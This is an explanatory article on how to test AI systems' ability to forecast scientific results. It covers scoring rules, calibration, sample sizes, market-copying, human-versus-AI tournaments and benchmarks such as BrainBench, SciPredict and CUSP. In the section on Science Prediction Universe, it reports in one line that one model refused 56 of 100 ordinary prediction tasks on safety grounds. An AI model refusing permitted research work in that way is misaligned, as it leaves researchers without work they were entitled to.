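This is a problem when the judges make mistakes too. If they get 5% of verdicts wrong, they will record a claim that is 99% likely to be true as true only 94% of the time. Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster can then improve its logarithmic score by keeping its probabilities within certain limits, which are best set at 9% and 91% if 5% of verdicts are wrong and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Verdicts in science are often uncertain. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication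 success*, studied methods for deciding whether a repeated experiment confirms the original, and found that one original and one repeat often hold too little information to tell. The Brier score is therefore the safer main score for scientific claims.

### Calibration and skill

A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 10% of the claims it rates at 10% come true, about 60% of those it rates at 60%, and so on. Calibration helps anyone who has to act on the probabilities, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual claims.

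Paleka and colleagues show how a better-informed forecaster can look worse calibrated, using the election of a pope from 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed one gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five favourites wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the informed forecaster first, with 0.0085 against 0.0099.

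A raw Brier score also means little by itself. If 10% of claims come true, always saying 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and always saying "no" scores 0.10. Both look excellent next to the 0.25 that a forecaster gets for always saying 50%, yet neither forecaster can tell a good claim from a bad one. Testers therefore calculate skill relative to a reference forecast:

*skill* = 1 − *agent's Brier score* / *reference Brier score*

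An agent that scores 0.08 on these claims has a skill of 1 − 0.08/0.09, or 0.11. An agent that scores 0.20 on claims of which half come true has a skill of 1 − 0.20/0.25, or 0.20, although its raw score is much worse. The reference score in the denominator can come from the base rate, a simple rule or a group of people.

Averaging scores across easy and hard claims can hide skill at predicting rare events, which matters most. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions does better, averaging about 0.10. Bold scientific claims are usually in the rare group, so testers should report scores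 for that group separately.

### How many claims a comparison with people needs

People and agents should forecast identical claims from the same material, without seeing each other's answers. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the forecasting website Metaculus came close to this in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters, whom the site selects for their record, answered 99 of the questions it also gave to AI systems, or bots. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had the last hour and a half. Equal time would mean little because a bot can read hundreds of pages in minutes, but testers should at least report the time and money each side spent.

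Metaculus picked its team of ten bots from 173 entrants by their scores on questions other than the 99 shared ones. Picking the ten best on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on them.

To compare two forecasters, testers subtract one's Brier score from the other's on each claim, then average the differences. This pairing removes much of the noise from claims that are hard for both. The number of claims needed depends on the standard deviation *s* of the paired differences and the true average difference *d*:

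*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With *s* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.02, the test needs 7.84 × 56.25, or about 440, claims. A sealed test with 100 claims could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.04 or more.

The formula assumes that the claims are independent. If ten claims all concern enzyme E, one surprising fact about the enzyme can settle most of them, so they provide less information than ten claims about different enzymes. For groups of *m* claims whose paired differences have a correlation of *r* within each group, testers need to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so testers need about 1,230 claims instead of 440.

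### Correlated bets and copied forecasts

Related claims also give entrants a reason to gamble. Paleka and colleagues describe a contest to forecast a long series of coin flips. A hidden toss decides beforehand whether every flip will have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%, which gets a logarithmic score of −0.69 per flip. A gambler who says two-thirds throughout gets −0.64 if the chance is two-thirds and −0.87 if it is one-third, which averages about −0.75. The gambler scores worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If another gambler bets the opposite way, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster in a long contest.

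Forty claims about a disease could all depend on whether one popular theory of it is right. If it is, an agent that assumed so could top a ranking based on those claims, even if its developer never intended the agent to make that assumption. With many agents in the contest, some will be overconfident in the direction that turns out to be correct. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one big surprise affects only one of them. Spreading the claims over unrelated topics also limits the effect of a single surprise.

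An agent can also do well by copying people. Many benchmarks take their questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. An agent that finds the price can match the human crowd by repeating it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made forecasts on the benchmark ForecastBench that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

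In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well forecasters would score on that benchmark by copying the market price. The benchmark's index runs up to 100, and always answering 50% scores about 50. On market questions, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

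Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the agent the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much the agent improves on it. Most new scientific claims have no prediction-market price, so testers would have to collect forecasts from specialists. They can withhold these forecasts from the agent to measure its independent skill, or show them to the agent to measure what it adds.

### Scientists forecasting science

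Scientists have already taken part in such contests. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* explains that a scientific hypothesis rarely becomes certain on a particular day, so traders need something more definite to bet on, such as the outcome of one experiment. Replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment, are well suited to this.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. Researchers traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, which usually meant a statistically significant effect in the original direction. They also gave their own probabilities in a survey. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) combined this project with three later ones. In the table, a probability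 of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success. The third column, added for comparison, shows how often a forecaster would have been right by always predicting the more common outcome.

| Project | Findings | Constant guess | Survey | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 63% | 58% | 70% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 54% | 67% | 75% |
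| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 51% | 66% | 73% |

The researchers knew something about which findings would replicate, but the constant guess did as well as the market in economics and better than the survey in the first project. The traders were also too optimistic, since prices averaged 63% and only 49% of the findings replicated. In a later project, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organisers calculated the starting prices from the original studies' p-values. Those prices classified 76% of the outcomes correctly, but the final prices, after trading, classified only 69% correctly. An agent that beats specialists at this task may therefore be no better than a simple rule.

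DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, collected forecasts from 208 academics of how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 treatments, such as different payments or psychological encouragements. The experiment recruited 9,800 people, according to VoxEU. The average of the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An agent that beats a typical specialist may therefore still be less accurate than the average of several specialists' forecasts, so testers should report both comparisons.

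Accuracy did not correlate with academic rank, citations or experience with this kind of experiment. The experts did better than non-experts overall, but not at ranking the treatments by effectiveness. Testers who want a strong human team should therefore choose members by their scores on earlier forecasts rather than by reputation. However, the 15 treatments all used the same task, and non-experts have everyday experience of what makes people work harder. They may do worse relative to experts on questions such as how enzymes behave, where they have no such experience.

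### AI and the best human forecasters

On general questions, mostly about politics, business and other current events, AI has almost caught up with the best people. Metaculus compares its two teams with a head-to-head score, which for an event that happens is

100 × ln(*bots' probability* / *professionals' probability*)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals performed equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six tournaments. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 70%.

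| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The bots have improved since 2025 by far more than chance would explain, but the recent results do not prove that they now match the professionals. In spring the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much variation, reliably detecting a true lead of 1.25 points would take roughly 1,650 questions, and the spring comparison had 99. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered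 its score, and all 274 together scored −12.08, so developers can't make up for weak forecasters by averaging more of them.

ForecastBench results are similar, but the comparison with humans is weaker. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and update their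 forecasts.

Dominus's analysis partly supports the institute. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two that came close to demonstrably beating the market price. Because others had singled them out before the analysis, they can reasonably be tested without the correction for 527 tests, and both then did better than the price. The best AI system therefore probably adds information beyond the market price, while most of the others would have scored better by copying the price.

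### From news questions to scientific claims

These tournaments contain little science. According to Paleka and colleagues, 259 of the 6,402 questions in an early ForecastBench set (4%) were about science and technology, and half came from a single database on armed conflict. News questions also tend to give forecasters information that a new hypothesis does not, such as a market price, a long series of past values or a status quo that usually continues. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions was "no".

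Scientific claims are often conditional forecasts. For example, "Blocking enzyme E will reduce scarring" is a forecast of what will happen if somebody intervenes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They are working on a new benchmark for such questions. AI's performance gap between conditional and ordinary questions may already be smaller than the old test suggests.

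Alexander's other example is about research. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This looks more like a systematic error than bad luck, and experience with elections and share prices evidently did not prevent it.

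An agent with a good record in forecasting tournaments is worth testing on science, but the record can't replace that test. Testers could measure how well forecasting skill carries over by giving the same dozen agents several hundred news questions and several hundred scientific claims. If the agents that did best on the news questions also did best on the scientific claims, later teams could use news questions, which resolve within weeks, to choose which agents to enter in a slow and expensive live test.

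## What happens when AI predicts the result of a described experiment

Forecasting tournaments contain little science, so several research groups have tested AI directly on experiments. A model reads an experiment's setup and predicts the result, and testers compare the prediction with the measured result. In some tests the models beat specialists, and in others they get three-quarters or more of the answers wrong. Much of the difference comes from how the testers pose the question.

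### Real and altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* introduced BrainBench, the best-known early test, in 2024, using models from 2023 or before. Each question shows the original abstract of a neuroscience paper and a version with changed results but the same background and methods. For example, a rise in brain activity might become a fall. The task is to pick the original. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each version and counted the more probable one as the model's choice.

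The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that 171 neuroscientists judged nine cases each, while the models judged 200 cases written by experts and 100 written by GPT-4. The models averaged 81% accuracy and the neuroscientists 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Health Tech World's *AI can predict study results better than human experts, study finds* reports that neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert in a topic reached only 66% on it.

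The original abstracts were public, so the models might have memorised them. To check, the researchers compared the probability that a model gave each abstract with how far an ordinary compression program, which uses only the text itself, could shrink it. If a passage is far more predictable to a model than its compressed size would suggest, it was probably in the training data. The abstracts showed no such pattern. This check can detect word-for-word memorisation, but it could miss a finding that the model had learned from a differently worded source.

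A model might also prefer the original abstract because the altered version reads awkwardly or contradicts the methods. PsyPost's *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* notes that accuracy fell when the models saw only the passages containing the results. They must therefore have used the background and methods too, but they may have used them to spot a contradiction with the altered results. BrainBench is good evidence that older models could recognise a plausible finding, but it didn't test whether they could state one.

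### Survey experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues, in a paper published in *Nature* in 2026, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments. The experiments measured 469 effects in nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants in total. In a typical experiment of this kind, some people read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same question. GPT-4 received a description of a respondent, the message and the question, and estimated the respondent's answer. The researchers repeated this for many imagined respondents, with and without the message. The predicted effect was the average answer with the message minus the average answer without it.

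The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. An earlier working paper by the same group, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff, and this figure matters more because memorised results can't explain it.

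GPT-4, a model from 2023, could already predict the results of one complicated study. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of effect sizes in an experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 0.07, so being able to read the description was not enough to predict the results.

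GPT-4 predicted the order of the effects more reliably than their sizes. Bickley, an economist who commented on the *Nature* paper, writes that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still 1. But the sample size a study needs depends on the inverse square of the effect, so a team that trusted the doubled figure would recruit about a quarter of the people it needed. Halving the predictions would help on average if the next experiments resemble the 70 in the archive. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones also gave better predictions than either alone.

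### Laboratory experiments

Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology have proved much harder to predict. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists turned recent papers into 405 prediction tasks, each of which cost about $830 and took about 18 hours of expert work. Each task describes the set-up and the measurements, and the AI must predict the outcome in one of three formats: a multiple-choice answer, a free-text explanation that must meet up to ten written criteria, or a number that must fall within an accepted range.

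The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the best at the end of 2025, got between 14% and 26% right. A separate group of human experts got about 20%. The best models did slightly better than the experts, but both were usually wrong.

To avoid contamination, Sehwag and colleagues used only papers that appeared after 31 March 2025, a date they place after the models' training cutoffs. A stricter rule would require papers to appear after a model's release, and many of these would not qualify because GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. But any leak would have raised the scores, so the low scores, if anything, overstate how well the models predict results.

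The experts were far better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. As the experts' ratings rose from lowest to highest, their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80%. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Because the experts' overall accuracy was 20%, they can have given the top rating to no more than about a fifth of the questions. But a laboratory could rely on their answers to those questions and run the other experiments. It could not do the same with the models' answers, because the models' ratings don't indicate which answers are more likely to be right.

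Background information written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points. When the models wrote their own, accuracy often fell because they tended to add irrelevant details and wrong assumptions.

These models worked without tools. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, a benchmark from November 2026, gave newer ones up to eight hours, a processor for heavy calculations and access to the web. An agent receives a list of candidates, such as 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differ in one additive, and ranks them by a measured outcome such as yield. The score is the Spearman rank correlation:

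*score* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of candidates and *d* is the difference between a candidate's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random rankings average 0. With four candidates, swapping the middle two gives 1 − 6 × 2/60 = 0.8.

One hundred tasks come from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026. Because agents could find those results online, the testers hid the names of the source studies, logged all searches and told agents to stop if they came across the answer. Agents that saw identifying details did not score detectably higher. The other 16 tasks use unpublished experiments, so they form a small test whose answers agents can't find online.

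Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the public tasks, with 0.478 after an adjustment for which tasks each model completed. It completed only 44, mostly in materials science, and refused the other 56 on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431 at its medium setting. At its maximum setting it ran almost five times as long and did no better. These scores also depend on how Tu and colleagues chose the tasks. They avoided series with an obvious trend and candidates with nearly equal results, and they selected most of the tasks partly by how well GPT-6 Astra had done in a pilot.

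The eleven configurations that completed at least nine of the unpublished tasks averaged between 0.21 and 0.41, but scores varied widely by task. When agents ranked battery electrolytes by how well they conduct, all thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they withstand, none of the twelve that gave an answer scored above 0.07, and one scored −0.55. Chemists have published conductivity measurements for decades, so an unpublished result may still be easy to predict from older ones. The 16 tasks come from only four series of experiments, and half concern one family of antibody fragments, so they provide little evidence about laboratory science in general.

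The agents also shared many of the same wrong expectations. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other and 0.33 with the measurements. Averaging several agents' predictions would therefore remove less error than averaging those of the same number of independent forecasters.

### Which AI research idea works better

For agents that do AI research, the useful prediction is which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers and asked which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after the model's cutoff of June 2024. With a search tool limited to papers from before that date, the trained model got 77% of the test pairs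 right.

A new method usually beats the older ones in the paper that introduces it, so a system could do well simply by choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also found that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system.

The researchers describe untrained models, including GPT-4.1 at 52%, as no better than random guessing. That may be too harsh. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. But a model that always favoured, say, the longer idea would score roughly 50% without any skill, so the 52% doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 has any.

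For the human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Wen and colleagues call this seven-pair difference a large margin, but with only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%. The researchers spent nine minutes on each judgement, which is little time for a decision that in practice might commit months of work.

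The cleanest result comes from 35 unpublished projects carried out by researchers recruited for a study of AI-generated ideas. When given pairs of these projects, the system was right 63.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even 35 independent comparisons would give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 80%.

Smaller models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1% on 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5, which had no such training. They did not compare the models with humans.

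The main test set shared no ideas with the training set, but the two overlapped in date. The small model could have learned from one 2022 paper which techniques were doing best that year, and used this to predict results in another. The leaderboards were also public. Mule and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which are the hardest to predict. They report that the model's skill carried over to a second set of 705 pairs, from papers published in 2024 or later and from other fields. This result is better evidence of forecasting than the headline figure.

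Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models on experiments run for the studies, so the exact results could not have been in the training data. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and code 288 changes to programs for old data-science competitions, then measured how much each change affected the program's score. Five models read the code and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that predicted and actual changes shared about half their variation. GPT-6 Astra reached an R² of 0.38, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, reached 0.13.

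The 82% may be higher than an agent would achieve in real research. To get a mix of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, and a reader can sometimes tell from an idea whether it was meant to help or hurt. An agent wouldn't have this clue in ordinary research, where every idea is meant to help.

They also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For Opus 5.5, an actual change of 2 units went with a predicted change of about 1.2, a slope of 0.61. But any forecaster with incomplete knowledge shows this pattern, because the largest changes are partly luck that nobody could have foreseen. If a forecaster's predictions were the right size on average, this slope would equal its R², here 0.49. Someone deciding whether to run an experiment needs the opposite slope, from the prediction to the result:

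*slope from prediction to result* = R² / *slope from result to prediction* = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 unit, the real gain was about 0.8 units on average. For the other four models, it was 0.62 to 0.72 units. By this measure, the models' predictions were too large, as GPT-4's were for survey experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, also estimated how accurate a prediction could be. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments, knowing the earlier results from the same project. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that nothing would change gave an average error of 0.61. Repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each showed that random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and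 0.21.

### Why the scores differ so much

Part of the spread is only a difference in units. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, a correlation *r* can be converted into the share of pairs that a forecaster would put in the right order:

*share in the right order* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

The conversion is rough, but it comes close to the result in Tu and colleagues, who report a median score of 0.40 and a median of 64% of pairs in the right order. The formula gives 63% for a score of 0.40. For Bansal and colleagues, *r* is the square root of 0.49, or 0.70.

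| Test | Models from | Best or typical result | As a choice between two | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | 2023 or before | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Hewitt and colleagues, surveys | 2023 | *r* = 0.85 | about 82% | Similar or slightly worse |
| Wen and colleagues | 2025 | 77%, or 64% on 45 pairs | the same | 49% on the 45 pairs |
| Mule and colleagues | 2025 | 77% | 77% | Not tested |
| Bansal and colleagues | 2026 | R² = 0.49 | about 75% | Not tested |
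| Tu and colleagues, public tasks | 2026 | 0.478 | about 66% | Not tested |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 2025 | 26% | no conversion | about 20% |

On this scale, most of the results lie between 64% and 82%. SciPredict is the outlier mainly because of its answer format. A model that correctly predicts that a new catalyst will increase the yield would get a two-way choice right, but it would fail a numerical question if it answered 60% and the accepted range was 70–80%. Within SciPredict, accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on free-text questions and lowest on numerical ones.

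The correlation also depends on the mix of effects, because some are easy to guess. Suppose one survey experiment tests three messages that shift opinion by 9, 10 and 11 points, and another tests three that shift it by 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 10 for every message in the first and 2 for every message in the second cannot rank the messages within either experiment, but its predictions for all six have a 0.98 correlation with the results. This may explain part of GPT-4's success. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which typically compare many treatments for the same outcome. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

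Fields differ in how completely an experiment can be described. In a survey experiment, the model can read exactly what the participants read. A description of a chemical reaction leaves out impurities, the state of the equipment and the chemist's habits. But the field alone doesn't predict how well a model will score. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on one routine machine learning task and 0.39 on another.

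A description can unintentionally hint at an experiment's result, because the person who wrote it usually knew the result. Tu and colleagues reduced this risk by describing all candidates with one neutral template and listing them in random order. Wen and colleagues had a model summarise each idea from the paper that contained the results and told it to leave the results out. They looked up the original papers for the older methods, because authors often describe competing methods briefly and unfavourably.

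As of late 2026, the best models are clearly better than chance at predicting experimental results. They usually get the direction right when the effect is large, but are unreliable about its size. It is unclear whether they are better than specialists, because the comparisons with people used models from 2025 or earlier, and the tests of the newest models compared them with chance or simple rules. Repeating one of these newer tests with a few dozen specialists would cost little compared with building it.

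### The experiments somebody else chose

Like most sealed tests, all of these measure how well models predict results, not how well they choose questions. Jaffe and Sherburn say their benchmark leaves out several parts of research judgement, including picking problems worth solving. Bansal and colleagues let models propose the changes, but the researchers chose the competitions and the score to improve.

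Good predictions could still help an agent choose experiments. If it can predict that an experiment will almost certainly fail or succeed, it can spend its budget on one whose outcome is in doubt. This requires distinguishing reliable predictions from unreliable ones, which the models in SciPredict did not do.

A model may also score highly partly because the results were easy to predict. Bradley Love, one of the researchers behind BrainBench, said in Times Higher Education's *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans* that the models' success suggests a great deal of science follows existing patterns. If 80 out of 100 results are what any specialist would expect, a model that always gives the conventional answer scores 80% and misses every surprise. Testers can detect this by collecting specialists' forecasts first and reporting the model's accuracy separately for the results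 that the specialists got wrong. Wen and colleagues did something similar with pairs of ideas in which the more mathematically complex one had lost. Complexity often misled the human experts on these pairs, but not the trained system.

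## What happens when AI predicts where science will go next

Besides how a planned experiment will turn out, laboratories and funders want to know which advances are coming, by what route and when. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) test whether AI can predict this. Their benchmark, CUSP, is built from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. About three-quarters come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and most of the rest are AI papers that were popular online.

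One advance concerns the mu opioid receptor, the protein through which morphine and fentanyl relieve pain and slow breathing. When a drug activates the receptor, a partner protein releases one small molecule and binds another, called GTP. In December 2025, researchers reported two compounds that favour the release of GTP over its binding. In mice, one strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

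GPT-4o turned each abstract into up to four types of question, and a second model, Grok-3, rejected faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did badly on the opioid advance:

- Whether: asked if somebody would show this by December 2025, it said no. Asked about an altered version, in which the compounds do not strengthen pain relief, it said yes.
- By what route: given four possible mechanisms, it chose compounds that activate the receptor less efficiently.
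- How: it had to propose its own solution, which a model graded from 0 to 10.
- When: it predicted November 2029, almost four years too late.

The table shows the results for advances that came after each model's training cutoff.

| Model | Right route out of four | Right on whether | Own solution, out of 10 | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 49% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
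| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 53% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 48% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 52% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 53% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 43% | 45% | 3.5 | 4 months late |

Wu and colleagues conclude that current models reason well about existing science but have limited ability to predict what comes next. The scores for routes and solutions partly support this, but the yes-or-no scores and the dates are much weaker evidence.

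### Why the yes-or-no scores are near chance

Of the yes-or-no questions, 2,755 describe what a paper found and count as yes, while the other 3,656 describe an altered finding and count as no. Always answering no would get 57% right, more than any of the six models did. GPT-5.4 answered yes to 63.5% of the real findings and 60.3% of the altered ones. Four of the other models answered yes to altered findings more often than to real ones.

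The way Wu and colleagues built the questions may explain much of this. They don't argue this themselves, but their examples support it. In one, a thin film blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference at a thickness of one micrometre, and the altered version raises this to 75. Suppose a forecaster's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 decibels. It will accept the real claim 50% of the time and reject the altered one 69% of the time, so it will get only about 60% of such questions right even though its estimates are roughly right.

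Some of the "no" labels are also doubtful. The checkers compared each altered claim only with the original abstract, so "no" means that this abstract doesn't support the claim, though other research might. For example, one abstract reports that in certain catalysts, interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of the oxide support. The altered claim adds that this holds for particles below two nanometres. The abstract doesn't mention particle size, so the claim may well be true, but CUSP scores a "yes" as an error.

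An altered claim can be easier to satisfy than the real one. The altered opioid question, for example, left out the conditions about fentanyl, breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rejected the real claim partly because it was so narrow. That was sensible, because most claims that specific don't come true by a given date. Nearly half of these did, but only because GPT-4o wrote them from papers that already existed.

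A further test by Wu and colleagues helps to separate poor forecasting from poor questions. They let four models search the web, with no limit on dates, for 500 randomly chosen advances. The models could find the papers themselves, so any remaining errors were not failures of forecasting. GPT-5.4 got 96% of the route questions right but only 60% of the yes-or-no questions, where the best of the four models reached 78%.

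The human results show that the questions can be answered with some success. For 100 advances in AI, people who received the same background material as GPT-4o got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for the model. They also did better on routes, with 67% against 40%. However, they answered after many of the advances had happened. Although they were told to skip any they recognised, they could still know roughly how far AI had progressed, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some familiarity may have remained. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models in the test.

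Showing the real and altered claims side by side, as BrainBench does, would remove the effect of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no. For a true forecast, testers need questions written before the outcome was known, such as whether an ongoing trial will meet its main goal.

### Dating advances that have already happened

CUSP scores a predicted date by its distance from the month in which the advance became public:

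*date score* = e^(−0.1 × *months of error*)

Predicting the exact date scores 1, and an error of six months scores 0.55. Each of the six models predicted dates that were too late on average. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias that could delay investment in fast-moving fields.

But every advance in CUSP had already happened when the researchers collected it. Even an unbiased forecaster would date such advances too late on average, because the set leaves out those that take longer. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this truncation problem. Suppose 100 possible advances will arrive evenly over the five years from September 2025. A forecaster that cannot tell which will come first predicts that each will take 30 months, and its average error over all 100 is zero. By the end of March 2026, about 12 have arrived, after 3.5 months on average. For those 12, the forecaster's predictions are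 more than two years too late on average.

The models may still have a bias towards late dates, but these scores can't show how large it is. Wu and colleagues' comparison doesn't help measure it. They report that always predicting the average date of the advances after GPT-5.4's cutoff would score 0.857, compared with the model's 0.270. But nobody could have known that average beforehand, and because all the advances fell within seven months, any date near the middle scores well.

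The same effect helps explain why LLaMA 3.3, the worst model at choosing routes, got the best date score (0.500). Its predictions cluster around mid-2025, which happens to fall within the period CUSP covers.

### Recognising a route and finding one

GPT-5.4 scored 79% on route questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and open web search raised the route scores of all four models tested with it, so these questions have answers that a model can check. They are still easier than real forecasting, because each question states the goal that somebody will reach and includes the method that worked among its four options.

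When the models had to propose a method themselves, they rarely proposed the one that scientists used. The solution score averages four grades, and only one of them, called alignment, measures how closely the proposal matches the actual method. GPT-5.4's proposals were much more detailed than GPT-4o's but only slightly closer to the actual method. The grade for technical detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, while alignment rose from 2.2 to 3.3. These grades are rough, since the model judge's overall scores had a correlation of just 0.34 with human scores on 60 answers. A proposal that differs from the published method might also have worked.

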